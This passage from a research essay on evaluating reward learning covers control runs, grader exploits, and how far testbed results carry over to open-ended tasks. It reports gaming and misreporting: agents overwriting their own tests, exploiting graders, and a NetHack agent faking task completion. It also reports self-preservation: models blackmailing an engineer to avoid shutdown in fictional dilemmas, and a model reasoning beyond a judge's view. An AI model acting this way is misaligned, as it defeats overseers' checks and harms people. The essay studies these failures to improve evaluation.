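Most of the evidence that Gupta and Joshi collected on agents concerns programs that check the result, so it bears only indirectly on learned rewards. Even those programs often accept bad work. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks. When language models wrote the tests, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. On tool-use tasks graded by scripts, 13 leading models exploited the grader in 0% to 22.3% of cases.

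Agents can also tamper with the grader. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, the policy could overwrite its own test program. In two of eight runs, it learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone, and tampering peaked at 80% to 90% of attempts. A reward model that reads only a transcript has less information than a program that runs the code, so it is probably no harder to fool.

Process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution, can also be exploited, although rewarding each step seems a natural way to handle delayed consequences. In one case from the survey, rephrasing the answers without changing their content removed 43% of the reward gained in training. In another, training a small model on such a reward cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 71% to 31%. These experiments didn't involve tool use, where judging a step also means predicting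 its effect on the outside world.

### Running the controls on text

The untrained model first needs a fair test, with the best prompt, answer format, sampling settings and length limit the researcher can find. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 4.8% to 72.0%, even though the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions. Wu and colleagues measured 67.6% for the same model without training by leaving out the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Most of the apparent gain may therefore have come from learning to answer in the expected format. The reward still mattered for learning the format, since the model learned nothing when half the rewards were reversed.

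The researcher should then run trivial-reward controls. For preference learning, useful ones are:

- A length-only reward, with a target close to the average length that the learned reward produced.
- A coin toss for each answer.
- A reward model fitted to the same answer pairs with the votes shuffled. Unlike a coin toss, it gives the same answer the same score every time, so the policy can learn to exploit its quirks.

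A constant reward is no use with GRPO because it makes every advantage zero. Each condition needs several runs, and the researcher should report their average and spread. Random rewards make accuracy drift up and down, so stopping at the checkpoint with the best test score adds information about the correct answers that the reward did not contain.

Experiments should test at least two model families, including one that doesn't improve when trained with uninformative rewards. Some test questions should be newer than the models' training data but similar in type and difficulty to the old ones. If the new questions differ in type or difficulty, a lower score on them could mean either that memorisation no longer helps or that the task has changed.

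Human raters should compare answers of similar length without knowing which model wrote them. They need time, reference material and, for technical answers, the relevant expertise. To see how much their preferences depend on appearance, the researcher can have some raters judge the answers quickly and others judge the same answers with enough time to check them. During training, the researcher should plot the learned reward next to the careful judgments.

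For agents, the judge should inspect the final state of the files or accounts, using tests that the agent can't read or change. Comparing its judgment with one based only on the transcript shows what the transcript leaves out. The researcher can also test the reward model on failed runs that end with confident messages, and rerun some of the checks later to catch delayed damage.

### An audit of a published gain

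In Shao and colleagues' table, the run that rewarded correct answers gained 29.1 points. The run that assigned rewards by coin toss gained 21.4 points, or 74% as much, which leaves 7.7 points attributable to the reward's information about which answers were correct.

The baseline gives a second estimate. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the untrained model scored 50.6% with its chat template, close to Shao and colleagues' 49.4%, but 72.2% without the template.

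| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Accuracy | Compared with 49.4% | Compared with 72.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on random rewards | 70.8% | +21.4 | −1.4 |
| Trained on correct answers | 78.5% | +29.1 | +6.3 |

Compared with the stronger baseline, random rewards lowered the score by 1.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 6.3. With 500 questions, the standard error of each score is about two points, so the 1.4-point drop could easily be noise. The 6.3-point gain is probably real, though much smaller than the headline gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers, including this one, and found that most had underreported the untrained model's score.

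The two studies may have used different generation settings, and the trained models might also score higher with another prompt. A proper comparison would use the best prompt found for each model in the table.

The reward's information matters more clearly on new questions. AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, is newer than the models' training data. Rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage on this test, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. One question is worth 3.3 points, so even the largest of these changes is little more than one extra correct answer. Rewarding correct answers was also the only approach that substantially improved the OLMo models. The reward's information therefore contributed to learning, but it accounts for roughly six to eight of the 29 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH-500.

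## Judge what a testbed result says about open-ended tasks

Someone who has run all the checks on a testbed knows what produced the score there. Their next decision is usually about a different task with no benchmark, such as running a kitchen or maintaining software. The testbed result helps with that decision only if whatever caused the success is also present in the new task.

Many such tasks are open-ended. To judge a testbed result, it is most useful to define an open-ended task by what it lacks. Take the job of looking after a software library for a year:

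- It has no informative ending. The job stops after a year, whatever state the library is in.
- It gives few signs of progress. A week of careful restructuring may leave the library behaving exactly as before.
- Its situations don't repeat. Each bug report arrives once, in code that has changed since the last one.
- Its consequences take a long time to arrive. A poor design may cost nothing until someone tries to extend it months later.
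- Success is hard to see. A reviewer who reads one change can't tell whether the library is getting easier to maintain.

Most tasks lack some of these aids and keep others. Software has automated tests, for example, which catch some mistakes within minutes.

### The argument against carrying results over

The case for ignoring a testbed result has three premises:

1. The method succeeded on the testbed because of features such as informative endings or visible goals.
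2. The new task lacks those features.
3. Nothing else in the new setting does their job.

If all three are true, the testbed score gives no reason to expect either success or failure on the new task, because nobody has tried the method without help. Predicting failure takes separate evidence, such as a run in which the method's score collapsed without the help.

The premises also need to be tested separately for each feature of the environment. A walking result, for example, might depend entirely on the rule that ends an episode when the robot falls, and not on determinism. In that case, the method could still work in an unpredictable factory that has a reliable alarm for failures.

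### Whether the score depended on the testbed

A small calculation shows why this matters more than how high the score is. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a method works without help from the environment. If it does, it scores well on the testbed 90% of the time. If it doesn't, it still scores well 80% of the time, because this testbed provides the help. After a good score, the probability that the method works without help is

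0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33

so you have learned almost nothing. Now suppose the researcher removes the leaks, and a method that needs help scores well only 20% of the time. The same good score raises the probability to about 0.66. The numbers are invented, but a control run is what tells you which of the two calculations applies.

The controls described earlier suggest that good scores on the Empty gridworld and HalfCheetah-medium depended on the testbed, but that the learned reward accounted for most of the score on Maze2D-umaze.

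#### Behaviours that the recordings didn't demonstrate

Shin and colleagues also taught behaviours for which the benchmark had no reward. They changed CartPole so that every run lasted 200 steps, even if the pole fell or the cart left the screen, and recorded 1,000 runs of random control. They then used preferences between recorded clips to teach three behaviours: balancing the pole, spinning it clockwise and spinning it anticlockwise. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 200, that showed each behaviour with the cart in view.

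| Behaviour | Random recordings | Agent trained for it |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning anticlockwise | 72 | 190 |

The endings gave no information about the requested behavior, and copying the recordings would have produced little balancing. The two spinning agents also serve as controls for each other. A pole can't turn both ways at once, so the agent that spun it anticlockwise for 190 steps spun it clockwise for at most 10. The agent taught to spin it clockwise did so for 128 steps. Both learned from the same recordings, so the difference of at least 118 steps probably came from the preferences. A trivial reward could explain both results only if each agent had spun the pole in the requested direction by chance.

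In an open maze, the same method taught an agent to circle in either direction, stay near the top, or trace a "2" or a "Z". In another maze, 25 selected comparisons taught it to take a longer route to the goal and avoid a forbidden region. All six participants in a pilot study taught the agent to circle.

These results show that reward learning doesn't always need informative endings or good demonstrations, but they come from very small environments. CartPole's state has four numbers, and the sign of one of them gives the direction of spin. A viewer can recognise each behaviour within seconds. The balancing agent still failed for almost half of its steps, and the spinning measure doesn't include speed, although the preferences were for spinning as fast as possible. Most of the evidence for the maze behaviours is pictures of the agent's paths, and one of the authors supplied the preferences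 for anticlockwise circling.

Christiano and colleagues had the same difficulty with measurement. They used about an hour of feedback to teach an agent in Enduro to keep pace with the traffic. Enduro awards points for getting ahead, so a leaked score can't easily explain this behaviour. But as with the backflip, they could judge it only from videos. They point out that tasks without a reward function are the ones where the method would be useful in practice. The experiments closest to the intended use therefore have the weakest measurements.

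### Whether the new task really lacks these features

Two games have served as halfway points between ordinary testbeds and open-ended work. Neither lacks every aid.

| | CartPole | Building a house in Minecraft | NetHack |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it ends | The pole falls | The agent stops or runs out of time | The character usually dies |
| Signs of progress | Reward at every step | Walls go up, but no reward arrives | Written messages and a score |
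| Situations | Nearly identical starts | A different world each time | A new dungeon each game |
| Delays | Very short | Minutes | Up to thousands of turns |
| Seeing success | Obvious | A matter of taste | Winning is obvious but very rare |

#### Minecraft tasks with human judges

The MineRL BASALT competitions, whose design Shah and colleagues described in 2021, used four Minecraft tasks: finding a cave, making a scenic waterfall, building an animal pen, and building a house that suits its village. Teams received a short written description of each task and a set of human demonstrations, but no reward function. Judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the agent that did better, and a rating system similar to Elo turned these choices into scores. The house-building task allowed 12 minutes, or 14,400 steps at 20 steps per second.

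BASALT also took away the score that researchers use for tuning. With an ordinary benchmark, a researcher who has 20 demonstrations can leave out one at a time, retrain, and keep whichever set earns the highest true reward. A method that looks automatic in a paper may have depended on many such choices, which nobody can make this way on a task without a true reward.

*Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks in Minecraft* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes the winning entry in 2021. The team cloned a navigation policy from the demonstrations and used human labels to train a network that recognised things such as caves and animals. A hand-written program chose what to do at each point, and no agent was trained on a learned reward. The competition let teams use any approach, so this result shows what people could build in a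 few months rather than what reward learning can achieve. A high rank in an open-ended contest therefore isn't automatically evidence for reward learning.

In the 2022 BASALT competition, teams could start from a model that OpenAI had pretrained on about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos. The winners again combined learned components with hand-written rules. Human players still received much higher ratings than any agent, according to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023). BASALT ratings are relative, so an agent's rating can rise because the other entries are weak. Researchers should therefore also report how often each agent completed the task.

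#### Imitation and learned rewards in NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game in which death is permanent and every dungeon is new, so a memorised sequence of actions is useless. In a 2021 competition, hand-written programs beat neural networks by a factor of more than four in median score. For *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus recorded the winning program's games and trained networks to imitate it. Their best network trained only on recordings scored 127% higher than earlier ones, but still well below the program it copied. More data and larger networks alone did not close the gap. Unlike Walker2d, NetHack therefore gives a reward learner room to improve on cloning.

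In *Motif* (2023), Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues showed a language model pairs of the short messages that NetHack prints, such as a note that the player has found a hidden passage, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward to its answers and trained an agent on that reward. Surprisingly, the agent achieved a higher game score than one trained directly on the score.

This result weakens the second premise as well as the third. NetHack's messages are frequent signs of progress in English, so the game provides more feedback than its length suggests. The language model had learned enough in pretraining to interpret those messages.

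In one task, the agent trained on the learned reward together with a reward for reaching a character called the Oracle. It learned to make its own character hallucinate instead, so that a nearby monster looked like the Oracle and the environment counted the task as done.

These Minecraft and NetHack results help explain what makes such tasks hard, but they date from 2021 to 2023, so they are poor evidence of what current agents can do.

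### Whether pretraining can take their place

The strongest objection to the argument is to its third premise. A simulated hopper starts training with no prior knowledge, so any hint from the environment is valuable. But a language model has already been trained on text about software, cooking and ethics, so it may need only a little feedback to pick out what people want from among the concepts it has already learned.

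Anthropic's work on its Claude models provides evidence for and against this. In an earlier study, models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of the relevant alignment data came from ordinary chat without tool use, which they conclude had been enough for models that mostly chatted but not for agents that act on their own.

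This is close to a direct test of whether learned preferences carry over. When the researchers used the company's preference model, a reward learned from its chat training, to select good examples of agent behaviour, the examples worked even less well than those chosen by a language model with written instructions. They believe the preference model was badly calibrated about what good behaviour looks like in these dilemmas.

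#### Training on the test and training on something else

The researchers then tried several sets of training data on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in dilemmas like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
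| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good on the test alone. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of those audits, even though its training data looked least like the test. A researcher with only the original test could not have told a narrow fix from a broader improvement.

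The quality of the advice strongly affected the misbehaviour rate. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19% instead of 1%.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

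Varied training helped too. The researchers added tool descriptions and more complex instructions to chat-based training tasks, though the model had no reason to use the tools. Misbehaviour on the agent tests then fell somewhat faster during training. A small change to a testbed can therefore affect how far its results generalize.

Most of these experiments used supervised training on written examples, so they are evidence about generalisation, not about learned rewards. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward.

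#### Evidence that the effect is fragile

Other teams have had less success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs between pretraining and later training. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. The two kinds of document led to similar scores on more realistic chat and agent tests.

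The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so their results don't directly contradict each other. One plausible explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour and so reinforced what the documents taught, while general training in reasoning may have had no such effect. A benefit may not survive a kind of training that the researchers didn't test.

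Results also vary between models. OpenAI researchers found that reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness led to broad improvements. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), a replication, found similar results with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, including better behaviour in subject areas left out of training, but much weaker results with other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data weren't good enough to improve those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

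Pretraining and other early training can also push a model toward the wrong goal. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about their intended values, then gave them identical alignment training, and the models could still end up with different values. As with learned rewards, the same training examples can fit more than one goal, and which one the model adopts depends on something outside the examples.

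Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A judge reading such a model's transcript has less evidence to use, so success and failure become harder to recognize as models improve.

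The third premise is therefore too strong as a general claim about language models, but pretraining isn't a dependable substitute. A researcher has to test whether it is adequate in a particular case.

### What scores on paid work can show

The best evidence that AI systems can handle open-ended work comes from tests of the work itself. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human evaluators decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

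A rise this large in 13 months suggests that success in testbeds is at least somewhat informative about practical work. The projects have no built-in reward, and many would take a professional hours or days. But each still has the aid of a written brief and ends with a product that an evaluator can inspect. The index doesn't measure whether a building plan causes trouble during construction a year later.

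We also can't tell from the score how much of the success is due to reward learning. Pretraining, training on tasks with checkable answers, tools, and the amount of computation per task could all have changed between the two results. The published score is compatible with reward learning adding about 6 points, if Fable 5.2 would score 35% without any preference training, or about 36 points, if it would score 5%.

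Even with the right comparison runs, there may be no single way to split a gain between components. Suppose a full system scores 40%, but only 10% without reward learning, 5% without its improved pretraining, and 2% without either. Removing reward learning lowers the score by 30 points and removing the improved pretraining lowers it by 35, which adds up to more than the 38 points gained in total because the two depend on each other. It is more useful to ask how much worse the system becomes when only reward learning is removed.

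### How to extend each claim

Before extending a testbed result to a new task, the reader should identify which of the five aids the testbed had and the new task lacks. For each one, the reader needs either a control run that removed it or a named substitute with evidence that the substitute works. The evidence needed depends on which claim the reader wants to extend.

| Claim | What the testbed result should show | What the new task still requires |
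|---|---|---|
| The policy performs well | It succeeds from varied starts where blind replay fails | People judge its finished work, and judge some of it again later |
| The feedback was needed | Trivial rewards and shuffled votes score clearly lower | The same comparison, starting from the same pretrained model |
| The method recovered the reward | New agents succeed on the frozen reward after a change that breaks a coincidence in the data | The reward agrees with careful judges on outcomes from the new task, including rare and bad ones |
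| The result will carry over | It passes all seven checks, with human judges and realistic delays | A trial that lacks the same aids as the full task |

In Shin and colleagues' CartPole experiment with spinning agents, for example, the fixed episode length and the opposite directions of spin are good evidence that the feedback was needed. They don't show that the learned reward would work on a different cart, because nobody reused it on one. Extending the result to a year of software maintenance would also require evidence about long delays and hidden mistakes, which CartPole can't provide.

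Trials of open-ended tasks are expensive, so they tend to be small. If judges prefer the new agent in 60% of 50 comparisons, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and the two agents could easily be equally good. With 400 comparisons, the standard error falls to about 2.4 points. Measuring rare failures takes even more trials. If an agent completes 100 independent trials without a serious failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. That 3% bound applies only to situations like those in the trial.

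### What a paper should report

Readers can apply these tests only if the paper contains the necessary details. A paper on reward learning should report:

- how episodes end, whether their length varies, and whether the agent can see a score or the number of lives
- where any recordings came from, and how well behavioural cloning and trivial rewards do with them
- how much the starting states vary, how much randomness the environment has, and how well blind replay does
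- how long the clips are, how long consequences take to arrive, and how many comparisons ended in a tie
- who or what judged the clips, what instructions the judges received, and what they could see
- how new agents perform on the frozen reward, with the learned return and the true return or human judgments side by side
- how the researchers chose their settings, and whether the true reward or the test score influenced the choice
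- for a pretrained model, its best score before reward learning and any training data that resemble the test
- every training run, including the failures, with the spread between runs

The item about settings is the easiest to leave out, and it matters most for open-ended tasks. If a team tuned its method using the true reward, its result shows how well the method works with information that won't be available in the new task. The team can correct for this by choosing all its settings on one group of tasks, then running the method once on another group and checking the true reward only at the end.
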